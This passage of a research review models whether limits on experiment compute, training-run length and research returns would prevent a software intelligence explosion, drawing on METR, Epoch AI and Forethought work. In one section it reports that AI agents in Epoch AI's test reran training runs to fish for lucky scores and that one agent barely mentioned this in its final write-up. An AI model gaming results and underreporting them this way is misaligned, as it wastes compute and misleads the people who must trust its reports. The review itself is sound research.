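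Each training run in this contest also takes only 86 seconds on eight H100s and costs 30 to 60 cents, so an agent has little reason to think hard about whether to run it. An experiment on 1,000 chips for three days costs over $100,000 and would justify far more thought. The study can't show how sparingly the agents would run experiments that expensive.

The agents' judgement still played a part. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer thought roughly 70% of the changes made by the best two models were good enough to accept, but described them as mostly fiddling with knobs. By contrast, the two human contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, 18 for one and 8 for the other. Each record took at most about $500 of compute, compared with about $3,600 of labour, and one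 contributor told METR that the bottleneck was ideas. But the contributors paid for much of their compute themselves, whereas nothing in the set-up rewarded the agents for saving it.

More efficient agents would have spent less, but METR doubts that they would have found larger speed-ups. The measure also misses some useful changes. For example, one of Opus 4.8's changes stopped training runs from randomly running out of memory. The maintainer rejected it because it did not make training faster, but in ordinary research a fix like this would prevent failed runs.

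The study also shows that random variation between training runs limits every kind of saving. Because training times and losses vary, METR repeated each apparent improvement more than 40 times, and all the apparent progress by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. Thinking harder can't remove this noise, and detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many runs. As a recipe gets better and the remaining improvements get smaller, confirming them takes more and more compute.

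Newer models have done better on versions of the contest. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* ranks 18 models by how few training steps their recipes need when the models may change only the optimizer and related settings. The starting recipe takes 3,290 steps and the human record is 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 3,010 in a day and 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap. In September METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on a budget version of the speedrun. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

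These contests reward the kind of search that agents are good at. When Prime Intellect required its two agents to propose new optimizer ideas, none beat the baseline. The agents set their records in the other rounds by combining methods people had already published.

### Epoch AI's test of a whole research project

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could make a discovery of their own. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

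Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to have come from existing work. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its final write-up. Reruns like these use compute without testing a new idea, and people then have to check the agents' reports.

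Newer models did better, but they had an advantage because they seemed to already know about SDPO. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably learned about it in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of the models matched the original paper's result, not even Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So even models that knew which idea works still had to get the details right by experiment.

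Owen and Bye conclude that AI is still far from automating AI research, but they note that progress has been very fast. The test covers a single discovery, which Epoch AI chose after people had already made it work. Many human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would also fail to find something as good. The result is therefore better evidence of how agents waste compute than of how far they lag behind a typical research team.

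### What better researchers might be worth

Automated researchers may develop much better judgement than these agents. The main estimate of how much that would help comes from the survey Forethought cites, in which the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo questioned eight AI researchers. The median answer was a sixfold speed-up if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher.

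That is a guess, but the NanoGPT contest provides some data on how unequal researchers are. According to METR, 10 of its 38 contributors account for 90% of the total speed-up, though this may be because they spent more time on it.

The sixfold figure also doesn't show where the gain would come from. If better researchers only got more done per hour, with the same number of experiments and equal weights in the CES function, a sixfold speed-up would require each to do the work of 36 median researchers at ρ = 0, and of about 100 at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4 it would be impossible or nearly so. If they also learned six times as much from each experiment, each would need to do the work of only six median researchers, whatever the value of ρ. The second explanation requires a much smaller increase in work per hour, but it assumes that the median researcher at a leading company now learns only a sixth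 as much as the best one would from the same chips.

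## How the length of training runs limits progress

Even a company that always chose the right experiment would have to wait for it to finish. If it has twelve independent ideas and each takes three days to test, it can test them all at once in three days. If each idea builds on the previous result, the twelve tests take 36 days. More chips would then help only by making each test faster, and more researchers would not help. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on crash programmes to build human-level AI, distinguishes between two limits on a project, how many approaches it can try in parallel and how soon it learns whether they work.

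The longest series of steps that must happen in order runs from one generation of AI to the next. Automated researchers find better algorithms, the company trains a new model with them, and the new model takes over the research. Suppose a generation takes twelve months, nine for research and three for training. If AI makes the research ten times faster but training still takes three months, a generation takes 3.9 months and progress is about three times as fast. Even if the research took no time at all, progress would be only four times as fast. This is an example of what programmers call Amdahl's law, that the steps that must happen in sequence limit how much a project can gain from parallel work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work done with AI.

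Research can continue while a model trains, and the company could get a new model every month by starting a run each month on a third of its training chips. But each model would still use algorithms that were three months old by the time it was ready, and it would be weaker because it was trained on fewer chips.

### Why training takes months

A training run is a chain of dependent steps. The model processes a batch of text, the training procedure adjusts its parameters, and the adjusted model processes the next batch. Trammell points out that more chips let a company run more of these chains side by side, but shortening any one chain takes better technology, such as faster chips. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to rely on better software to shorten a run.

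Companies can split each training step among many chips. According to an Epoch AI text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the original transformer trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs for around two months. But the chips have to exchange data, and adding chips increases the amount of data that has to move every second, which limits how many can usefully take part. Reinforcement learning can add a further delay, because a model that practises long tasks has to work through the steps of each task in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) argues that some problems in reasoning and decision-making need steps that depend on earlier ones, and that no amount of parallel hardware can efficiently replace these steps.

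Epoch AI estimates from 38 large language models that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at around nine months, a length companies would reach in about 2027, because a long run commits a company to algorithms and chips that are soon out of date.

A short calculation gives the same limit. A run that lasts T years uses algorithms that are T years old when it ends. If algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate k, the value of the run is proportional to T × e^(−kT), which is highest when T = 1/k. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and the performance of chips per dollar 1.35-fold, so k is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best length is then 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median estimate. (Its confidence interval is 6 to 14 months.)

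The best length for a training run gets shorter as software progress speeds up. If the supply of chips is fixed and algorithmic efficiency doubles every month, the best length is about 44 days. Eth and Davidson also expect companies to choose shorter runs during an explosion, because a model that took months to train would be outdated by the time it was finished.

### Trading capability for speed

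A shorter run on the same chips uses less compute, so the model will be worse unless training has become more efficient. The table compares Eth and Davidson's way of splitting a 30-fold efficiency gain with the two extremes. The table measures capability by the compute the old algorithms would have needed to train an equally good model.

| Use of a 30-fold efficiency gain | Length of the run | Capability, as a multiple of the old training compute |
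|---|---|---|
| All for capability | 60 days | 30 |
| Eth and Davidson's split | 20 days | 10 |
| All for speed | 2 days | 1 |

Each time the company splits a gain in training efficiency between a shorter run and a better model, it gives up a factor of three in capability. After three such rounds, the run takes a little over two days, and the model is as good as one trained the old way with 1,000 times the compute. If the company had kept to 60-day runs, the multiple would be 27,000.

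In the NanoGPT speedrun, all of the gain goes to speed. METR (2026) counts 77 records up to March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster, but the last model predicts text no better than the first. The contest also shows that short runs do not guarantee fast progress. Each run took only minutes, yet a new record came only about every nine days, so the length of the runs can hardly have limited the pace of progress.

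If an AI company used all its efficiency gains to shorten training runs, it would keep retraining the same model. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI both to take over a growing share of research tasks and to run on less compute, and fast progress on one cannot make up for slow progress on the other. Tadepalli's model leaves out training compute, so it cannot be used to work out how best to divide the gains between shorter training runs and more capable AI.

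### Whether each run only has to be somewhat shorter

Eth and Davidson expect retraining to delay an explosion but not prevent it, because they think training runs could shrink toward zero length as long as each is "somewhat faster than the last". This condition is too weak, but shortening each run by a constant percentage would be enough. If the first run takes 60 days and each later run is 20% shorter than the one before, the runs take 60, 48, 38.4 days and so on, and any number of them takes less than 60/0.2 = 300 days in total.

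If the nth run instead takes 60/n days, the second takes 30 days and the third takes 20. These runs also approach zero length, but their total length grows without limit. In a third case, the runs shrink towards a minimum of 30 days, and the time above that minimum falls by 20% with each run. Each run is still shorter than the last, but a hundred of them take more than eight years.

| Number of runs | Total days if each is 20% shorter | Total days if the nth takes 60/n | Total days with a 30-day floor |
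|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 202 | 137 | 251 |
| 10 | 268 | 176 | 434 |
| 20 | 297 | 216 | 748 |
| 100 | 300 | 311 | 3,150 |
| Unlimited | 300 | no limit | no limit |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general conditions under which capability would grow towards infinity by a fixed date, as it does in the simplest equations for an explosion. The *generation times*, Ord's term for the time from one round of improvement to the next, must add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition. The improvements must also add up without limit. If generation times shrink only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, even astronomically large improvements in every round are not enough. But if generation times halve each round, a small fixed improvement per round is enough.

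The rule concerns an infinite number of runs, so it is a poor guide to the first few dozen. In the table, the 60/n schedule fails Ord's condition but stays ahead of the 20% schedule for the first 82 runs. By then, a run on the 20% schedule would take less than a tenth of a second, which nobody expects to happen. Ord notes that Eth and Davidson do not suggest that companies could keep shortening runs indefinitely, and he expects the time to train a new generation to reach some minimum. For a real company, that minimum matters much more than exactly how runs shorten toward it.

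### Progress with a minimum training time

If each training run takes at least 30 days, a company can train at most about twelve generations of models a year. Once it reaches that rate, progress can keep accelerating only if each generation is a bigger improvement than the last.

Progress can accelerate even if every training run takes the same amount of time, provided returns to research are high enough. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months, the number of automated researchers is proportional to algorithmic efficiency, and the first generation does half as much research as everyone before it combined. Suppose also that experiments are not scarce and that each generation's discoveries all go into the next model. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If r is 2, the first four generations improve efficiency 2.3-fold, 3.1-fold, 5.3-fold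 and 16-fold, which is 600-fold in a year. If each discovery improved the researchers immediately, the same equation would give infinite efficiency after six months. With three-month generations, the gain by then is only about sevenfold. If r is 0.7, the improvements shrink from 1.33-fold in the first generation to 1.24-fold in the fourth.

So a minimum training time rules out infinite progress by a fixed date, but on these assumptions the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. Ord calls this kind of growth super-exponential without a singularity, and considers it the default once a model includes the time between generations.

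Ord also describes a milder course that he finds quite plausible, in which every generation improves on the last by the same factor. Progress would speed up while AI took over the research and shortened the generation time. Once the generation time reached its minimum, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as AI approached some limit. This would not be a software intelligence explosion in the sense of sustained acceleration. Ord warns that it could still be dangerous, since research that simply ran ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

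It may be hard to tell these courses apart while they are happening. Ord gives the example of something that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This looks explosive, but if the pattern continued, it would not reach infinity in a finite time. He suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

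### How long retraining might delay an explosion

Davidson estimates the delay from retraining in a rough research note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimates that, without retraining, software would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. With retraining, the company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. In a very aggressive scenario, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

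Davidson's calculation seems to understate how much shortening training runs slows the acceleration. The sixth doubling of efficiency makes further ideas harder to find, as every doubling does, but it does not make the researchers more capable. In the growth law with λ = 1, needing five doublings to double the pace of software progress corresponds to an r of 1.25. Suppose efficiency doubles six times, with one doubling used to shorten training and research labour rising in proportion to the other five. The company then has 32 times the labour, but each percentage gain takes 28 times as much work, so software improves only about 15% faster than before. To halve the training time and also double the pace of software progress, efficiency has to double ten times. Davidson's main conclusion still holds, because progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but it accelerates much more slowly than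 he calculates.

His spreadsheet models do show longer delays. They start when AI has taken over all AI research and algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every month, roughly ten times faster than today. The table shows how many months pass before capability reaches infinity in the model.

| Doublings of software before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
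|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | no figure |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become shorter or companies can improve their models a lot without retraining. The more realistic column depends on how suddenly automation arrives. A company that automates its research gradually will probably have shortened its runs along the way. The formula for the best run length gives 44 days at the pace Davidson assumes, which is closer to the last column.

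Some features of the spreadsheets lengthen the delay from retraining, and others shorten it. The version with retraining spends only half its compute on research, while the other spends all of it, so part of the delay comes from doing less research. But the version with retraining also assumes that the AI researchers learn continuously, with each day's training adding to what they already know. They improve without waiting for a run to finish, and training has no minimum length. Davidson also assumes that a company can shorten training by spreading it over enough chips, and warns that retraining could otherwise slow an explosion much more.

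### Improving a model without retraining it

A company can get better automated researchers without waiting for a new model, by improving the prompts and tools around the existing one, fine-tuning it briefly, or making it run faster. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single techniques of this kind often improved a model in a particular domain by the same amount as a 5-fold increase in training compute, and occasionally by the same amount as a 100-fold increase. At 3-fold a year, a 5-fold gain equals about a year and a half of progress in pretraining. If such gains kept coming, the column without retraining would be the relevant one.

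An AI agent might rewrite the program around its model in seconds, but Ord expects the improvements from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, because that program is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training, meaning further training of a model after pretraining, as a possible way around long training runs, but find it unclear how far this can go.

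Post-training also needs good data. Companies now pay experts for demonstrations and build practice tasks from software that people have written. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that these sources run out once AI is better than the experts, so AI would have to produce better data than any that exists. The essay predicts that this will slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

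There is good evidence that improving a model without retraining it can produce large gains in particular domains, but this evidence doesn't show that a company could keep repeating those gains on the same model. Such improvements are therefore more likely to speed up research between training runs than to make new runs unnecessary.

### How much research fits between training runs

Shorter training runs help only if researchers can find enough improvements to put into each one. A million automated researchers with a month between runs have plenty of working time in total, but some of their work has to be done in sequence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests modeling this by assuming that a growing population of AI researchers first takes the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each addition to the workforce finds less work that it can do in parallel.

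Trammell's ceiling on how many researchers can be useful at once is a stricter limit. In the usual growth law, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage however many there already are. In Trammell's model, more researchers help only until their number reaches the ceiling. Better tools, such as the software Anthropic uses to run teams of agents, raise the ceiling.

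What happens after full automation depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the ceiling never matters, and the usual condition for an explosion holds. If it rises more slowly than the number of researchers but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

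Past data can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks the number of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so estimates of r come from years when the ceiling hardly mattered. An r above 1 would no longer be enough to produce an explosion on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

Trammell suggests measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and the same amount of time. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can grow.

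## Whether progress accelerates when compute stays fixed

Even if small experiments stay informative and training runs keep getting shorter, software progress accelerates only if the returns to research effort, r, are high enough. No company has run automated researchers on a fixed stock of chips, so people estimate r from years in which humans did most of the research and the stock of chips grew severalfold a year. Much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from how forecasters correct for that growth.

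### Estimating r from past progress

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the ratio of their growth rates. (The definition of r refers to cumulative effort, but a steadily growing quantity and its running total grow at the same rate.)

Research effort is hard to measure, so Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers as a proxy in Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They compared growth in the number of papers on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models with published estimates of how fast efficiency had improved in each field. Their central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, and its 90% interval, from 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one wholly above 1. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09, and the interval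 for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

Ho and Whitfill have doubts about both parts of the ratio. A count of language-model papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which owe much to computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for efficiency, so they had to assume that it grew at a constant rate. The fitted values of λ average 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. They consider such values unrealistic, but hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than λ or β alone.

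Some of these errors would make estimates of r too low. Companies use academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than their own, so counting it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise r. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining. Accounting for the growth of compute would instead lower r.

### How much of the credit belongs to compute

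Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. Each year, its staff grew about 2.3-fold and its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while efficiency improved about threefold. If staff were the only input, r would be 1.3. They instead give compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. By that measure, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, and r is 0.96.

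That figure still describes a company whose staff and chips grow together, whereas with a fixed stock of chips only the number of researchers grows. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), the relevant return is then r multiplied by labour's weight of one-third. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide all their estimates by three, which they say "puts them all below 1". The estimate falls to 0.63 for language models, 0.42 for computer vision and 0.32 for OpenAI. These are central estimates, and the top of the interval for language models would still be above 1, at 1.07.

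The weight of two-thirds is uncertain. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which gives compute a weight of 59%. A fuller count that includes stock given to staff gives about 75%. The corrected estimate for language models is 0.77 with a weight of 59% and 0.47 with a weight of 75%. An input's share of spending measures its contribution only if the company divides its money well.

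AI researchers' guesses imply a much smaller weight. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, cites interviews in which researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. If the pace of research is proportional to some power of compute, that power is about 0.22. The language-model estimate would then fall to 1.5. But these were guesses about a single cut in one researcher's compute budget, and a shortage a thousand times worse could slow research far more than the formula predicts.

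In their Forethought report, Eth and Davidson first estimated r at about 1 to 4, then used their judgement to lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 to account for the growth in compute. Under Cobb-Douglas, halving r is equivalent to giving compute a weight of one-half.

Bigger training runs can also inflate the measured gain in efficiency, which is the numerator of the ratio. Gundlach and colleagues found that some algorithms help mainly at large scale, so part of the measured gain would not have appeared without more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. For a given T, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T, at which point capability stays at T². Someone who measured r while T was growing would not see that the returns were about to fall to zero.

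Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to be less pessimistic. Companies may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they kept buying more chips. If their supply of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they had. Past data can't show how well that search would go, because the leading companies have had little reason to try it.

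### Counting past experiments consistently

Davidson points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but this was also happening in the years used to estimate r. A forecast that includes this effect in the future has to include it in the past too, which raises the estimate of past research effort and lowers the estimate of r.

The table applies this to the OpenAI figures, with σ = 1 and a weight of two-thirds on experiments. The last column shows the return when the stock of chips is fixed. Progress accelerates only if this return exceeds 1.

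| What counts as one experiment | Past growth in experiments | r | Return on fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of chip time | 3.7-fold a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| A test on a model of fixed capability | 11-fold a year | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| A near-frontier experiment, if companies ran equally many each year | none | 3.9 | 1.3 |

If the relevant experiments are tests on models of a fixed capability, OpenAI could run 11 times as many each year as the year before, because it had 3.7 times the compute and each test needed a third as much. Efficiency only tripled in response, so r is low. But this estimate needs no further correction for fixed compute, because the number of these experiments would keep growing after the supply of chips stopped growing, as each test came to need less compute.

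The return is higher than when chip time is what counts, but both returns would cross 1 at the same point, if efficiency had been improving about 30-fold a year. So when σ is 1, reducing the compute each experiment needs does not change whether progress accelerates, provided that the estimate of r comes from the same data on company inputs. It matters more when σ is below 1, because it removes the ceiling on research output.

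The near-frontier case gives the highest return, even though it is an argument that sceptics use. If the number of near-frontier experiments that companies ran each year did not grow, their progress came from adding people, and automated researchers could continue it the same way. This reasoning holds only if labour can replace experiments as readily as Cobb-Douglas assumes. Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate of σ is close to zero, and at that value extra researchers would add almost nothing.

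If efficiency grew faster, at Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for all stages of training, the three returns would rise to 0.67, 0.86 and 2.7. In the Epoch AI review that gives this guess, Ho writes that some earlier analyses assumed too little software progress, which made an explosion look less likely than it should. But they also ignored scale-dependent improvements, which made it look more likely, and Ho isn't sure which error is larger.

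### What the forecasts assume about experiments

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. They assume that efficiency initially doubles in 4.5 months, a recent estimate of today's pace. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Nine doublings then take about 17 months and make progress more than ten times faster.

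The calculation is cautious in that it includes no immediate boost from the company's new workforce, but it leaves out limits on compute and data. If compute had a weight of two-thirds and the number of experiments stayed fixed, each doubling would take about 46% longer than the one before, and the first three would take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months. The result also depends on the value of λ, which is doubtful. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, a tenfold speed-up would take about three years even without a compute bottleneck.

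Davidson and Houlden do include experiments, and they hold the compute for them constant. They set σ to 1 and give labour and compute equal weights. Their simulation begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone then delivers more than three years of AI progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it delivers more than ten. A year of AI progress here means the recent yearly progress from software and compute together, equivalent to about 10 times as much training compute. Since they credit software with half of that progress, three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress at the recent rate.

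A company that became six times faster on the first day and never accelerated again would still fit six years of software progress into one, so the 60% figure is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion in the sense of sustained acceleration. Davidson and Houlden assume that automation initially makes software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Under that distribution, the chance of an initial speed-up above six is already about 60%.

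That initial jump depends heavily on σ. Thirty times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast provide 900 times as much labour. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a 15-fold speed-up from this increase, after allowing for duplicated work. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, the speed-up would be less than fivefold even if no work were duplicated.

Their value of r, which already allows for fixed experiment compute, comes from a chain of adjustments:

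| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, doublings of efficiency per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The upward adjustments almost triple the estimate, and the evidence for them is fairly thin. For the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden rely on small machine-learning experiments that suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity that suggest 2.5. They reduce r by only a quarter to account for experiment compute no longer growing, partly because they think the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number has not grown. If they had divided r by three at that step, as Ho and Whitfill do, and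 changed nothing else, the final r would be about 0.5.

They treat 1.2 as uncertain and draw r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations. r also falls as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software of the first fully automated company. Progress therefore speeds up at first in about 60% of the simulations and eventually slows in all of them.

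In the Forethought essay on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year, which is five years of AI progress at 10-fold a year. This is somewhat lower than Davidson and Houlden's figures, which put the chance of five years of progress somewhere between 20% and 60%. The essay considers values of ρ from −0.2 to 0, whereas the simulation uses only 0, the most favourable end of that range.

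The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects better judgement to make up for much of the shortage of experiments. According to Davidson and Houlden, its analysis accounts for limited compute and estimates the gains from smaller experiments, better priorities, better designs and less waste. It estimates a fivefold speed-up from AI that can match the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from superhuman AI researchers. With equal weights, a 417-fold speed-up would require σ to be about 0.9 or higher, unless the researchers learned far more from each experiment.

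Three months after the AI Futures Project published a newer forecasting model, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI system that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automating programming earlier would start the process sooner, but it would not change how many experiments the chips can run.

### Simulations without experiment compute

Tadepalli's model produces a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. The model requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to become more efficient, and the return on each kind of progress must exceed 1.

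Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast AI takes over tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in METR's tests, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this growth that came from compute, he gets a return of 3.45, well above 1.

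For efficiency, the return is only 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. Efficiency has the lower of the two returns in 80% of simulations. Its growth rate also accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

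Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to span the published evidence. More importantly, adding experiment compute, which the model leaves out, would weaken efficiency, the side already close to failing. If chip time is what counts, compute has a weight of two-thirds and compute has grown at least as fast as staff, the efficiency return would have to be above 3 rather than 1, and fewer than 2.5% of the simulations reach that level. If near-frontier experiments are what count and companies have run a constant number of them, no such correction is needed at σ = 1. The 49% is therefore hardly evidence on whether experiments prevent an explosion.

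### A threshold for present-day AI

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They multiply r by how much research effort rises as AI improves, and by how much AI improves as algorithms improve. They estimate r at about 1, since algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. They measure the quality of AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7.

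On these figures, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over 16 points of progress since early 2025 and get about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising.

Here, too, experiment compute makes the true figure lower. A fourfold gain in staff productivity increases effective labour but does not make experiments four times as plentiful. If labour had a weight of one-third, research output would rise only about 1.6-fold, or 3% per point. Cunningham and colleagues note that research output rises less than staff productivity, but they do not calculate the difference because they have no data on how spending divides between staff, experiments and automated researchers.

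Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and improving that process further gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect AI to be better at improving some parts of training than others.

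The table compares the forecasts.

| Source | Result | Treatment of experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Tenfold faster progress after 17 months | Left out |
| Davidson and Houlden | About 60% for over three years of progress in one, about 20% for over ten | Held constant, with σ = 1 |
| Davidson | 10% to 40% for a 100,000-fold gain within a year | Held constant, with ρ from −0.2 to 0 |
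| AI Futures Project | 5-fold to 417-fold faster progress, depending on how good the AI is | Limited, but better judgement makes up for much of the shortage |
| Tadepalli | Explosion in 49% of simulations | Left out |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI's present contribution is below the threshold | One of the inputs to research, with no data on its share |

### Why more chips do not by themselves cause an explosion

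In practice, the stock of chips will grow. Steady growth makes progress faster but does not make it accelerate indefinitely, so it is not a reason to think an explosion is more likely than these forecasts suggest.

What a company can do with its chips depends on its *effective compute*, the number of chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of chips and efficiency. If the number of chips grows at a constant rate, that sum can keep rising only if the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising.

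More chips also help efficiency itself, by supporting more experiments and more automated researchers. Let g be the growth rate of the stock, γ the weight of compute, and σ equal to 1. After full automation, efficiency growth settles at

r × g / (1 − r(1 − γ))

as long as r(1 − γ) is below 1. With r at 0.96, γ at two-thirds and chips growing 2.5-fold a year, efficiency rises about 3.6-fold a year, not far from today's pace. If the stock of chips is fixed, g is zero and progress gradually slows towards a halt. But g does not affect whether r(1 − γ) reaches 1, the point at which growth would become explosive. When σ is below 1 and each experiment needs a constant amount of compute, efficiency growth eventually settles at r × g, or about 2.4-fold a year with the same figures.

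So even without an explosion, the supply of chips can determine whether progress continues or fades. Davidson and Houlden's forecast is conservative about total progress because it leaves out growth in compute. If compute accounts for half of recent progress, as they assume, its continued growth would directly add about half a year of progress every year. Larger training runs could also make scale-dependent algorithms useful, as in the example where capability equals min(A, T) × T.

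The argument changes if AI makes the stock of chips grow faster and faster. Better AI could earn more money, which would buy more chips, which would produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic feedback adds to the feedback through software, so together they can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. This would be an intelligence explosion, but not a software intelligence explosion, and it would be delayed by the time needed to build factories and data centres.

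### Tests that could settle more of the dispute

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of past data will resolve much, and argue for experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. In such a test, a team with ten times the compute should progress about 4.6 times as fast if compute's weight is two-thirds and λ is 1, but only about 1.7 times as fast if the exponent is 0.22, as estimated from the interviews.

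To measure σ, a company would have to vary both compute and labour, as Cunningham and colleagues propose. With equal weights and σ = 1, ten times the compute makes a team 3.2 times as productive, whether it has the usual amount of labour or ten times as much. At ρ = −0.4, the same increase makes a team with the usual labour about 2.4 times as productive, and a team with ten times the labour about 4.1 times as productive.

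Such a test would have serious practical problems. Important discoveries are rare, so chance could easily hide a real difference between a few teams. Teams in one company also share what they learn, which would make their results misleadingly similar. A short test might underestimate σ, because researchers need time to develop methods suited to scarce compute. A commenter on Ho and Whitfill's proposal preferred to study what prevents AI from doing the work at all, such as its difficulty in learning from few examples.

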